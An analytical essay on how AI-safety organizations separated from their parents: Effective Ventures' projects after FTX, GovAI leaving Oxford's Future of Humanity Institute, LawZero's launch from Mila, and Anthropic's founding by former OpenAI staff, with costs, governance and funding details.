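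Contracts come next, including leases, software subscriptions and bookings for future events. Many require the other party's consent before a new organization can take them over. EV UK transferred one office lease during the year and another soon afterwards, and its future lease commitments fell from about £3.5 million to about £55,000. The sponsor also usually owns the project's name, website, mailing list and written work, because its employees produced them. The sponsor can give these to another charity, but Apollo Research, which became a company, bought its intellectual property.

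Finally, the two sides divide the liabilities. Suppose a former employee sues in 2026 over something that happened in 2024, when the sponsor was the employer. The sponsor would probably be the defendant, but it would no longer have the project's money to pay the claim. It may ask the new organization to promise to cover such claims, or hold back part of the grant balance for a while. The new organization should want a limit on that promise and a statement that it isn't responsible for the sponsor's other projects.

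Some of these steps can delay all the others. The new organization must incorporate before it can open a bank account, apply for tax status or run payroll. Grants usually stay with the sponsor until the new organization has tax status, and staff can't safely move until the grants do. SAIF avoided that problem by waiting for its tax status before starting the transfer. A visa problem may delay only one person, but if that person is the director, the whole team may have to wait. A large claim against the sponsor can stop the process altogether, since a charity that may owe millions can't responsibly give its assets away.

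### Comparing the fee with the cost of operations

Leaving a sponsor saves its fee, but the new organization has to pay for the services the fee covered. The budget below uses invented but plausible figures for two US projects and assumes a 10 percent fee, the low end of the usual Model A range.

| Yearly cost (illustrative) | Project raising $1.2 million | Project raising $3 million |
|---|---|---|
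| Sponsor's fee at 10 percent | $120,000 | $300,000 |
| Own operations staff | $110,000 | $165,000 |
| Bookkeeping and payroll service | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| Audit and tax filings | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Insurance | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Legal advice and software | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Total for own operations | $190,000 | $280,000 |

Independence would cost the smaller project an extra $70,000 a year and save the larger one $20,000. If leaving cost the larger project $60,000 in legal fees and staff time, it would need three years to earn that back. At a 15 percent fee, the smaller project would lose only $10,000 a year by leaving, and the larger one would save $170,000. A small project with a cheap, competent sponsor therefore has little financial reason to leave, so its case for leaving has to rest mostly on control and risk.

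A flat fee can also hide what operations cost the sponsor. EV UK charged projects according to their use of central services. In the year to June 2024, it spent £6.2 million on support, about 26 percent of its non-grant spending. That year was unusual, with £1.7 million spent on professional fees, and the support total includes rent. Even so, a sponsor with these costs would have run out of money quickly if it had charged 10 percent.

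### Why Effective Ventures let its projects go

EV grew out of an umbrella body created in 2011 for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. By November 2022 it also housed GovAI, the grantmaker EA Funds, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and an online forum. The projects' combined budget exceeded $100 million. EV had no chief executive, and its only in-house lawyer had started that July.

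That month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX and its foundation had given EV large sums, and two of EV's trustees also held positions at the foundation. Some EV projects had already spent money that the foundation had promised but never paid. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024) is the best account of what followed. Zachary Robinson became chief executive of EV's American charity in January 2023 and later also ran CEA. He was therefore defending decisions he had helped make, but he also listed many mistakes.

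The projects within each charity were legally a single organization, so a claim over one project's donation threatened the others, including projects that had never dealt with FTX. EV's lawyers urged silence, so for several months EV restricted what staff across the projects could say publicly about FTX. CEA may have wanted to explain itself to a worried community, but other projects would have shared the legal risk and gained nothing. An outside investigation found no evidence that anyone at EV had known of the fraud. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

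In December 2023, EV announced both a settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate and its own break-up. The two charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*. EV said it could plan the release of its projects now that it considered the matter resolved. The estate's claim probably delayed the exits as well as motivating them.

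Robinson gave several reasons for the decision. Most of the projects wanted to leave. Their needs and tolerance for risk differed, which made common policies hard to write. A large pool of money attracts lawsuits, and having a dozen projects creates more grounds for them. Trustees spent far more time on EV than charity trustees usually do, yet each project got less attention than its own board could have given it. EV also had two boards and two chief executives, though in practice it was one operation.

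He still thought the field needed fiscal sponsors, and some project leaders had told him that joining EV had been a good choice. But he thought it would be better to start a new sponsor than to repair EV. That seems right, because most of EV's troubles came from putting large, well-known projects with little in common under boards that lacked the staff to supervise them. FAR.AI's sponsorship of one small project with a similar mission carried much less of that risk.

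### How long 80,000 Hours took

80,000 Hours had considered leaving at various points before the collapse. It looked into the question again in May 2023 and announced its decision that December in *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising* (80,000 Hours and Bowerman, 2023). It wanted governance and operations suited to the project, and less exposure to other organizations' financial, legal and reputational risks. The exit took effect on April 1, 2025, more than 15 months after the announcement and almost two years after the inquiry began.

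Part of the delay came from uncertainty about leadership rather than from paperwork. When the crisis began, EV UK made Howie Lempel, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, its interim head. He decided in October 2023 not to return, and 80,000 Hours had no permanent replacement until Niel Bowerman took over in January 2024. In its review of the period, 80,000 Hours (2025) described the interim arrangements as an obstacle to long-term planning. Without knowing who would lead it, the organization was poorly placed to choose a legal structure that it might keep for decades.

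80,000 Hours also set up a more complicated structure than SAIF's, with two British bodies that have separate boards. A registered charity receives donations and owns the intellectual property, while a non-charitable nonprofit company runs the website, podcast and advice service. In a reply to a reader, 80,000 Hours (2025) explained that the British regulator doesn't regard all of its work as clearly charitable, such as advising someone who is considering a job at a for-profit company. Donations to a non-charity are taxed less favorably, so a single non-charitable company would also have been a poor solution.

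The boards provided continuity, as they did at SAIF. The new directors and trustees that 80,000 Hours (2025) announced included EV's general counsel, a former EV board member who sat on both boards, and an employee of Open Philanthropy, which had supplied 80 percent of the general budget for the period around the announcement. The EV connections matter less each year as EV winds down. The Open Philanthropy connection may last longer, and it gives an employee of the main funder a vote on how the organization is run. In Open Philanthropy's favor, it kept funding 80,000 Hours through the separation, with a $6.6 million grant in October 2024.

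Giving What We Can, another EV project, announced its exit in the same month as 80,000 Hours and finished on August 31, 2024, with new charities in the US and the UK. EV had expected the whole process to take one to two years. But the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reported in *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) that it was still part of EV and that its exit had taken longer than planned.

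### What the exit cost

80,000 Hours has not published a separate figure for the cost of its exit. The closest public figure is for CEA. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $990,000 for the American side of CEA's exit (Good Ventures, *Centre for Effective Altruism — Spinout Costs (EVF USA, May 2024)*, 2024) and $460,000 for the British side (Open Philanthropy, *Centre for Effective Altruism Spinout Costs (EVF UK, May 2024)*, 2024). These total $1.45 million, and CEA's final bill could be higher because its exit ran late.

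The clearest cost to 80,000 Hours is staff. Its operations team added seven people from the third quarter of 2024 and took over human resources, finance and governance from EV. 80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts* (2025) implies an average cost of about $150,000 per full-time employee in 2024, so seven more would cost around $1 million a year. That is a gross figure, however, and some of the seven may have joined for other reasons. The organization budgeted $4.71 million for staff in 2025, almost the same as it spent in 2024, when its staff numbers still included a share of EV's operations team. The lasting increase may therefore be small, with most of the extra expense limited to the months when EV and 80,000 Hours were both doing the work.

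EV UK shrank from an average of 109 employees to 68 in a year. Its trustees no longer prepare its accounts on the assumption that it will continue. They first expected it to wind down "in 2025 or beyond", according to *Crypto-backed charity plans closure and £17m Oxford property sale* in Civil Society, a British news outlet for charities. By January 2026, they expected this to happen in 2026 or beyond. Until the last project leaves, EV still needs trustees, auditors and a finance team, with fewer projects to share the cost.

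## GovAI and LawZero: leaving a university

Spinning out of a university is more awkward than spinning out of a fiscal sponsor, which usually expects some of its projects to leave. A university employs its researchers, holds their grants and often owns their inventions. It also offers things that a young nonprofit can't, such as degrees for students and a name that ministers and journalists recognize. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) left Oxford as a team in 2021. LawZero, which launched in Montreal in June 2025, formed around one professor who kept his university post.

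### GovAI's years at Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Its researchers studied big questions about the future of civilization, including how humanity might destroy itself. FHI initially had funding for three years but operated for nearly nineteen.

Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, joined FHI in 2017 to set up a program on how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. The program became GovAI in 2018 and also absorbed people from an earlier group at Yale. Its subjects included China's AI industry and a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share extremely large profits. GovAI grew into the largest team at FHI, which had around 40 staff at its peak.

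There are two accounts of why GovAI left Oxford. In its announcement, GovAI said that Dafoe had been able to take a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI company. Oxford told GovAI that he could not hold both posts, and that GovAI could not remain an Oxford research center unless he did. GovAI therefore chose to become a nonprofit. It had already considered doing this because a nonprofit would have much less administrative overhead and could take on new activities. By then, most of its members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

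Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, was blunter in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), writing that GovAI left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the faculty's administration. He did not mention DeepMind in that context.

Both accounts can be true. The DeepMind job explains the timing, and the bureaucracy explains why GovAI didn't try harder to stay. The accounts probably differ in tone partly because of when they appeared. GovAI was still waiting for the university to approve several FHI staff taking part, so it had good reason to be tactful. Sandberg wrote after Oxford had closed his institute.

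### Who moved and who paid

In the announcement, GovAI expected five people from FHI to have prominent roles, if the university agreed. By the relaunch, Ben Garfinkel was acting director, Alexis Carlier was head of strategy, Anne le Roux ran operations and Toby Shevlane was about to join as a researcher. The philosopher Toby Ord had joined the advisory board instead of the staff. Dafoe was president, an advisory role, although GovAI had first said he would co-lead the organization.

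GovAI listed a core team of ten at the relaunch and 18 affiliates at other institutions. Its break with Oxford was only partial. Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI and headed its AI governance team. GovAI's office was in the same building as FHI's, so people who had worked together could still easily meet in person, which is rare for spin-outs.

Open Philanthropy had been FHI's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and it then backed GovAI. By July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from EA Funds, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. GovAI also thanked the Center for Emerging Risk Research for support.

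Open Philanthropy already knew GovAI's team through FHI and seems to have kept trusting them after they left the university. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, also joined GovAI's advisory board. As with 80,000 Hours, this gave the main funder a close view of the new organization, though an advisory board has less power than a board of directors.

GovAI left its university partly to avoid the administration. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), part of Effective Ventures, provided temporary fiscal sponsorship, so GovAI shared Effective Ventures' legal risks when FTX collapsed.

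Once independent, GovAI also had to deal with Dafoe's conflict of interest by itself. A reader of the announcement pointed out that a DeepMind employee would help lead an organization that studied how states should regulate AI companies, including DeepMind's owner. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from the relevant decisions. It also planned a board with no majority from industry, government or academia. It later published a conflict-of-interest policy and said that it did not accept money from private companies, but the reader wanted a rule against accepting it in future.

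That criticism was reasonable. Oxford's refusal, whatever its motive, would have forced Dafoe to choose between the company and the research center. As a nonprofit, GovAI could let him have a role in both. His move from co-leader to adviser reduced the problem, but readers of GovAI's work on regulation still had to trust its internal rules.

### What GovAI gave up and gained

After leaving the university, GovAI was no longer part of an institution that awards degrees. In 2018 FHI had started a scholarship for doctoral students at Oxford, which attracted people from law, engineering, medicine and zoology. A doctorate takes years and gives the student a qualification that employers understand. GovAI could offer a three-month summer fellowship, which is easier to run and reaches more people but does not replace a doctorate for someone who wants to be an academic.

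GovAI also lost the Oxford name and the academic posts that came with it. The damage was probably modest, since GovAI kept its own name and many of its members already had university posts elsewhere. Losing the Oxford name would have hurt an unknown group of graduates much more.

Leaving the university helped GovAI most in hiring. According to Sandberg, FHI found it nearly impossible to arrange a senior post for someone whose discipline belonged to a faculty other than philosophy. People without a conventional academic career were also very hard to hire. GovAI needed such people. Its team at the relaunch included leads for the economics of AI and for strategic modeling, and it was recruiting a chief of staff and researchers from any relevant discipline.

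Pay was another constraint at Oxford. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine history based on interviews with former staff, notes that new staff at FHI had to fit the university's pay structure, however much donors gave. An independent GovAI could set its own salaries, which matters when a good candidate may otherwise work for an AI company.

GovAI could also choose its projects more freely. It planned a conference and research prizes for its first year, and said it might later try making grants or funding scholarships. It gave itself about two years to experiment and said it would drop activities that didn't seem to be working. A university department can do most of these things, but each one may need a committee's approval.

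### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Faculty of Philosophy froze fundraising and hiring at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2020, according to the institute's closing statement. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024.

Sandberg's report describes the effects. Much of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant, which came from the largest donation in the faculty's history at the time, remained unspent because the faculty had too little capacity to hire people and then stopped FHI from hiring. FHI's administrators jokingly defined a unit of work, "the Oxford", as reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. From 2022 FHI could no longer update its website.

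Ough gives an example with more at stake. In 2020 an FHI researcher, Jan Kulveit, led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, and a philanthropic funder offered money to extend it worldwide. The grant would have paid for outside software engineers, but the university found it too difficult to accept, and the expansion never happened.

The freeze did thaw occasionally, when FHI could negotiate an exception. But by June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its size in 2017.

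Oxford has said little in reply. A spokesperson praised FHI's contribution to its field and said that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so, according to Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*. Ough sent the university detailed questions and got the same statement, which does not mention the freeze. The chair of the faculty declined an interview. Bostrom told Ough that the university had given him a more specific reason, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

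The faculty's best defense comes from people who worked at FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator there, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff traveled without filing risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the university's email system. FHI once forgot to cancel a visitor's SIM card, and the faculty had to pay the bill. These were small offenses, but FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and someone in the faculty had to deal with each one.

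The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 with a letter criticizing Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. Sandberg also accepted part of the blame. He wrote that FHI had not invested enough in university politics, had several times misjudged how its messages would be received, and had kept an informal structure too long as it grew.

A scandal made matters worse in January 2023, when Bostrom published and apologized for a 1996 email in which he made a racist claim about intelligence. The university suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist, and he returned to work. According to Bostrom, the university said that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The hiring freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so FHI was already in serious trouble.

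Nearly all the detail about the freeze comes from FHI's side, and Ough's magazine, *Asterisk*, receives money from the foundation that was FHI's biggest donor. Still, Oxford could easily have denied the main facts if they were false.

### Would GovAI have survived by staying?

If GovAI had stayed within FHI, it would almost certainly not have survived. It would have been under a hiring freeze from 2021 to 2023, just as governments were becoming much more interested in its subject, and its staff's contracts would have ended with everyone else's. The freeze would have been especially harmful to GovAI because it wanted to grow.

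GovAI might have done better as a separate center within Oxford. The Faculty of Philosophy was not opposed to AI research or to large donors. In 2021, the year GovAI left, the faculty gained an Institute for Ethics in AI, funded by the American investor Stephen Schwarzman. The institute is still part of the faculty, according to its *About the Institute*. The Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford group that used philanthropic money to study big questions, also outlived FHI. Ough describes it as "less zany than FHI and more academically legible", meaning that other academics could more easily see its purpose.

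GovAI was fairly legible too. It had published in *Science* and in *International Organization*, a leading politics journal, and a politics department might have suited it better than a philosophy faculty. But to stay at Oxford, it would have had to persuade another department to take it, and either Dafoe would have had to turn down DeepMind or GovAI would have needed a new director whom Oxford accepted. FHI's senior staff later tried and failed to move to the Faculty of Physics.

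My best guess would be a smaller and slower GovAI that did more academic research and less work with policymakers.

FHI also considered leaving Oxford in its final years, but its staff were reluctant to give up the connection. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. GovAI left while it had willing funders, a full team and a founder whose new job forced a decision. By the time FHI's position was plainly hopeless, many of the people who could have built a successor had already left.

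### LawZero and Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, helped pioneer the methods behind modern AI and is the most-cited researcher in his field. He also founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute, which is a nonprofit rather than a university. He turned to AI safety in 2023, and Mila incubated the project that became LawZero.

LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, which would be designed to understand the world and give honest answers, with reasoning that people can inspect. Companies increasingly train AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. A Scientist AI might serve as a check on these agents, for example by estimating how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm.

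In March 2025 Bengio announced that he would step down as Mila's scientific director and become its scientific advisor, according to Mila's *Impact Report 2024-2025*. LawZero launched on June 3 with more than 15 researchers. According to its launch statement (LawZero, 2025), the project's donors during incubation included the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

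The new organization had nearly $30 million, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*. That is about eight times GovAI's known grants by mid-2022. Training AI models costs more than writing policy papers, but the difference also reflects how much funders trusted Bengio. GovAI could show donors several years of work by a team, while LawZero had a research plan, which Bengio and others had set out in a paper that February, but had not yet built a system. A less famous scientist probably could not have raised as much for the same plan.

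Bengio expected the money to pay for about 18 months of basic research, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025). Axios warned that a nonprofit might struggle to raise the much larger sums it would need next. Bengio was confident and suggested governments might contribute.

He turned out to be right. A grant from the Gates Foundation first took the total past US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Then, in September 2026, Canada and Germany announced joint funding of up to C$300 million, as LawZero (2026) reported. LawZero will use it to open an office in Berlin and set up a partnership for computing power in Canada, according to Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Bengio had estimated that the launch money would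 last until about December 2026, a few months after the governments' announcement.

The new government money is in some tension with LawZero's reasons for being a nonprofit. At its launch, LawZero said this structure would insulate it from "market and government pressures". If the two governments pay close to the full amount, they will provide several times as much as all the earlier donors combined. Even if neither interferes, an organization that depends on two governments will think carefully before it criticizes their AI policies. But few private donors could pay for research on this scale, and the AI companies that could are the ones LawZero wants to check.

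LawZero relies on Bengio's standing, which it would have trouble replacing if he fell ill, lost interest or damaged his reputation. GovAI's founder took a full-time job elsewhere when it left its university, and the organization carried on under Garfinkel. LawZero has not had to manage a similar departure. Bengio was its president at the launch and is now co-president and scientific director, according to his website. Sharing the top job should help make LawZero less dependent on him, if the other president gets real authority.

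LawZero has also stayed close to Mila, which is now its "operating partner". Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart. In November 2026, the subtitle of *How to keep AI in check?*, an article in the Canadian magazine Be Giant, credited Mila with building Scientist AI, but the article itself described LawZero as the organization that Bengio had launched to build it. METR and the Alignment Research Center had a similar problem, but being confused with each other could embarrass either of them, whereas Mila and LawZero share a founder and can both benefit from the credit.

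Mila lost the full attention of its best-known scientist but kept him as an advisor. It now has a well-funded partner in the same city, working on a subject that also matters to Mila. This is a much better outcome for a parent institution than the one at Oxford, which lost GovAI and later closed the institute GovAI had come from.

### What a university can keep

Universities often own the inventions their staff make. British law gives employers the inventions that employees make in the course of their normal duties. American universities usually get the same rights through employment contracts, and the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 allows them to keep the rights to inventions from federally funded research. Canadian universities set their own rules, which vary.

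A researcher who wants to develop such an invention elsewhere normally has to license it from the university. The university may ask for royalties or, if the new organization is a company, shares. Negotiations can take months, and investors or funders may withhold money until the negotiations end.

Universities generally let academics keep the copyright in their articles and books, so a policy group such as GovAI can leave with most of what it has produced. Ownership is more complicated for LawZero because it is developing software and training methods. Bengio works for a university and for LawZero while advising Mila. If he has a valuable idea, all three might have some claim to it unless they have agreed in writing who owns what. Other researchers with two affiliations would need a similar agreement.

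Grants are harder to move. A grant for a professor's research usually goes to the university. If the professor leaves, moving the unspent money requires the same consents as leaving a fiscal sponsor, and the university may already have committed some of it to other people's salaries. The funder can avoid this problem by making a separate grant to the new organization. Open Philanthropy gave GovAI new money, and GovAI mentioned no transfer from Oxford in its announcements. This works well for a team with a rich and loyal funder, but a group that relies on government research grants may have to leave its money behind and raise more.

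Students have the least freedom to follow a founder who leaves. A doctoral student needs a supervisor at the university, and a nonprofit can't award the degree. If the supervisor leaves, the student may have to find another one who knows the subject, apply to a different university or give up. International students may also have visas that depend on their enrollment. A founder can keep supervising current students until they finish, if the university allows it. Bengio avoided the problem by remaining a professor.

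People who keep a university post while running a new organization need permission to hold both jobs, and universities treat such requests differently. Many let professors do a limited amount of outside work, often about a day a week, if they disclose it, but leading a new organization takes much more time than that. Oxford refused to let Dafoe combine his post with a senior job at DeepMind, but Garfinkel could lead GovAI while he was a fellow at FHI. GovAI did not say why Oxford allowed one arrangement and not the other. A large company with a commercial interest in the research is a more obvious source of conflict than a small nonprofit with the same aims as the fellow's institute.

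Even a friendly arrangement can put students and junior researchers in a difficult position. A student whose professor also runs an outside organization may feel unable to refuse to work on its projects, or may have to delay a thesis chapter because the organization wants to keep a result private. The professor must also decide which employer gets the best ideas and recruits. Bengio removed one of these conflicts by giving up the directorship of Mila. If he had continued to run both Mila and LawZero, he would have represented both sides in any negotiation over staff, computing power and credit.

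## Anthropic and OpenAI: founding a rival company

Around the end of 2020, a group of senior staff resigned from OpenAI, and in early 2021 they founded Anthropic, a company focused on AI safety. Unlike METR and GovAI, which never competed with their parent organizations, Anthropic competes with OpenAI. It trains large AI models, sells access to them and hires from the same small pool of researchers. In November 2026 it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). People in AI safety still disagree about whether its founders should have started it.

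### Why the founders left

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" to start a project that would probably do more research and less product development (OpenAI, 2020). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he looked forward to working with them "for years to come". Amodei told coworkers that they all shared the goal of safe AI. OpenAI gave no reason for the split. Such announcements are usually polite, and OpenAI's exit agreements limited what at least some former employees could say.

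In 2021 two people familiar with Anthropic's split from OpenAI told the Financial Times that it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, according to press quotations Matuschak collected in *Anthropic AI*. Amodei has since given similar reasons. He told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that he and a few colleagues had their own vision of how to make AI and what a company should stand for, NDTV reported. In a June 2026 interview he also cited distrust, saying he saw no point in arguing with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", according to Business Today (2026).

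The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in 2026. Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. They report that safety concerns and personal grievances were mixed together for years. In 2017, Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, suggested selling artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

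Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main backer, left in early 2018. Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, would not be in charge. Amodei later learned that Altman had told both men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job.

Other quarrels were about status. Amodei's sister Daniela, who helped lead the project that produced the GPT language models, refused to let Brockman join it. Amodei was angry that nobody had told him about a meeting with Barack Obama. At a meeting in early 2020, Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting. When Altman visited Amodei late that year to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would need to report directly to the board and couldn't work with Brockman.

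Sutskever testified under oath about some of this in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A jury later decided the case in OpenAI's favor, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. In 2023, Sutskever had sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo arguing that Altman lied and set executives against one another. One of his examples was that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says his impression was that the demands were unfair and that Altman should have turned them down.

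Sutskever wanted Altman removed when he wrote the memo, so he had little reason to take Altman's side. But he would have lost power if Amodei had run all the research. He also admitted that he didn't know the exact terms, and he still had a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified.

Anthropic's founders probably left OpenAI over both safety and power, and may have found it hard to separate the two motives, because anyone who expects a company to build AGI has a safety reason to care who runs it. If they had mainly objected to selling products, they would probably have built something quite unlike OpenAI. Anthropic's later history better fits a distrust of OpenAI's leaders, which the founders could act on by building a similar company and running it themselves.

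### The team and its first investors

The Amodeis and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined the new company, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Several had worked together on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Daniela Amodei, who led the exit negotiations and became Anthropic's president, also had experience outside research, in recruiting, engineering management and policy. Anthropic therefore started with a team that most founders have to recruit one person at a time.

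Few people in 2021 knew how to train a very large model. OpenAI had published the general method, but much of the skill was in details, such as keeping thousands of chips working on one job and deciding what to do when training went wrong. Some of the founders had also worked on scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model improves with more parameters, data and computing power. Their 2020 paper on language models reported that a tenfold increase in parameters lowered prediction error, or loss, by about 16 percent, provided that data and computing power didn't hold the model back. A team can use such a formula to estimate how good a large model will be from several small, cheap ones, before paying to train it.

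When Anthropic announced its first funding round in May 2021, it listed GPT-3, scaling laws and learning from human preferences among its team's earlier research (Anthropic, 2021). The founders had done most of the listed work at OpenAI, so OpenAI's best-known research also served as the new company's credentials.

Anthropic's first round, a Series A, raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who later donated to LawZero, led it. The other named investors were Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which also supported GovAI. Moskovitz and his wife supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, Daniela Amodei's husband, had shared a house with her and Dario Amodei and served on OpenAI's board.

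These investors were unusually well placed to judge the founders, and some already believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic. But the investors were also much too close to the founders to be independent judges. Anthropic named no ordinary venture capital firm among the investors in its first two rounds.

The second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, led it, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh took part. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. By then Anthropic had about 40 employees and had raised more than $17 million per employee.

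FTX collapsed seven months later. Effective Ventures had to repay what FTX had given it that year, but Anthropic kept its money because FTX had bought shares, which the bankruptcy estate sold to other investors in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. A company can survive an early backer's collapse more easily than a charity can, at least if its shares have gone up.

### What stayed at OpenAI

OpenAI kept its customers, its computing deal with Microsoft, and GPT-3, along with the code and data used to train it. Anthropic therefore had to write its own training code, collect data and find chips, which is largely why it needed so much money so soon. It said it would spend its first funding round on "computationally-intensive research" and its second on large-scale infrastructure for experiments. It released its chatbot, Claude, in March 2023, more than two years after the founders resigned and about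 four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

California law helped the founders because the state generally refuses to enforce non-compete agreements, contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. The founders could use their skills at the new company immediately, as long as they took no trade secrets.

Anthropic's founders still faced legal questions about their work at OpenAI after they left. Authors who sued OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to question Dario Amodei about two collections of books used as training data. They alleged in *Plaintiffs reply re Dario Amodei* (2025) that he had directed the acquisition of pirated material. In March 2025 a judge ordered him to answer questions for six hours, according to Miller's *Anthropic CEO can be questioned in OpenAI copyright cases, US judge says* (2025). That November the plaintiffs also asked for documents from Daniela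 Amodei and Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, according to Bloomberg Government's *Authors Suing OpenAI Over ChatGPT Want Anthropic Founders' Files* (2025). The founders of any AI company could face similar demands years after leaving an earlier employer.

OpenAI lost its head of research and its head of safety and policy in one month. It gave Mira Murati responsibility for research, products and partnerships. The business recovered, and less than two years later OpenAI had the most popular chatbot in the world. Its safety work may have suffered more, because the people most willing to challenge Altman had left, but there is no good way to measure that.

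In November 2023 the founders briefly had a chance to return. OpenAI's board fired Altman on a Friday, and that weekend its directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever, a board member, testified that he didn't know which side had suggested it. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* reported that the board had approached Dario Amodei. Both Amodeis joined a call with the directors. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles. He said he was "very unhappy" with the idea, while the other directors were more open to it. The talks ended almost at once, and Altman was soon back in charge.

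### The case for a safety-minded competitor

Anthropic's defenders assume that somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not cautious people take part, and they would rather have a developer at the frontier that takes the danger seriously. Such a company can study the most capable models directly, which matters because some problems may appear only in large models. It can also start what Amodei calls a "race to the top" by adopting a safety practice, showing that a business can succeed with it, and putting pressure on competitors to follow.

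The defenders' best evidence is that Anthropic's main competitors adopted their own versions of its responsible scaling policy. According to Beth Barnes, the team that became METR came up with most of the central idea. But as a small nonprofit, it had no models to apply the idea to, so it needed a company to adopt it first, and Anthropic did.

Anthropic has also given experienced safety researchers somewhere to work, including the 30 whom Barnes could name from memory. They have more computing power and better models than they would have had at a nonprofit. Whether this is a net benefit depends on how much of their work other companies can use and what they would have done otherwise.

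Anthropic has sometimes supported rules that would also apply to it. During an argument with Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, Anthropic told Fortune (2025) that Amodei had called for a national transparency standard for AI developers, including Anthropic.

In 2026 Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and barred the company from Pentagon business. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision that September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

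The Pentagon dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for a principle, but weaker evidence that others will follow. During the dispute, Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to do classified work for the Pentagon. A race to the top works only if customers, employees or governments reward the company that goes first, and in this case the government punished Anthropic.

### The case against another racer

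Critics think Anthropic mainly added another strong competitor to a race that was already dangerous. Each company has less time to test its models if a rival may release a better one next month. Some also blame several of the founders for helping to start the race by scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. The founders did not do this alone, since Sutskever and Amodei set the direction of OpenAI's research together. Critics also say the founders used the trust of people who cared about safety to get money and staff for a company those people might not otherwise have supported.

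Before leaving OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished two kinds of AI company. A "market" company tries to improve the world by selling useful products, while a "public good" company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market, according to To Vima.

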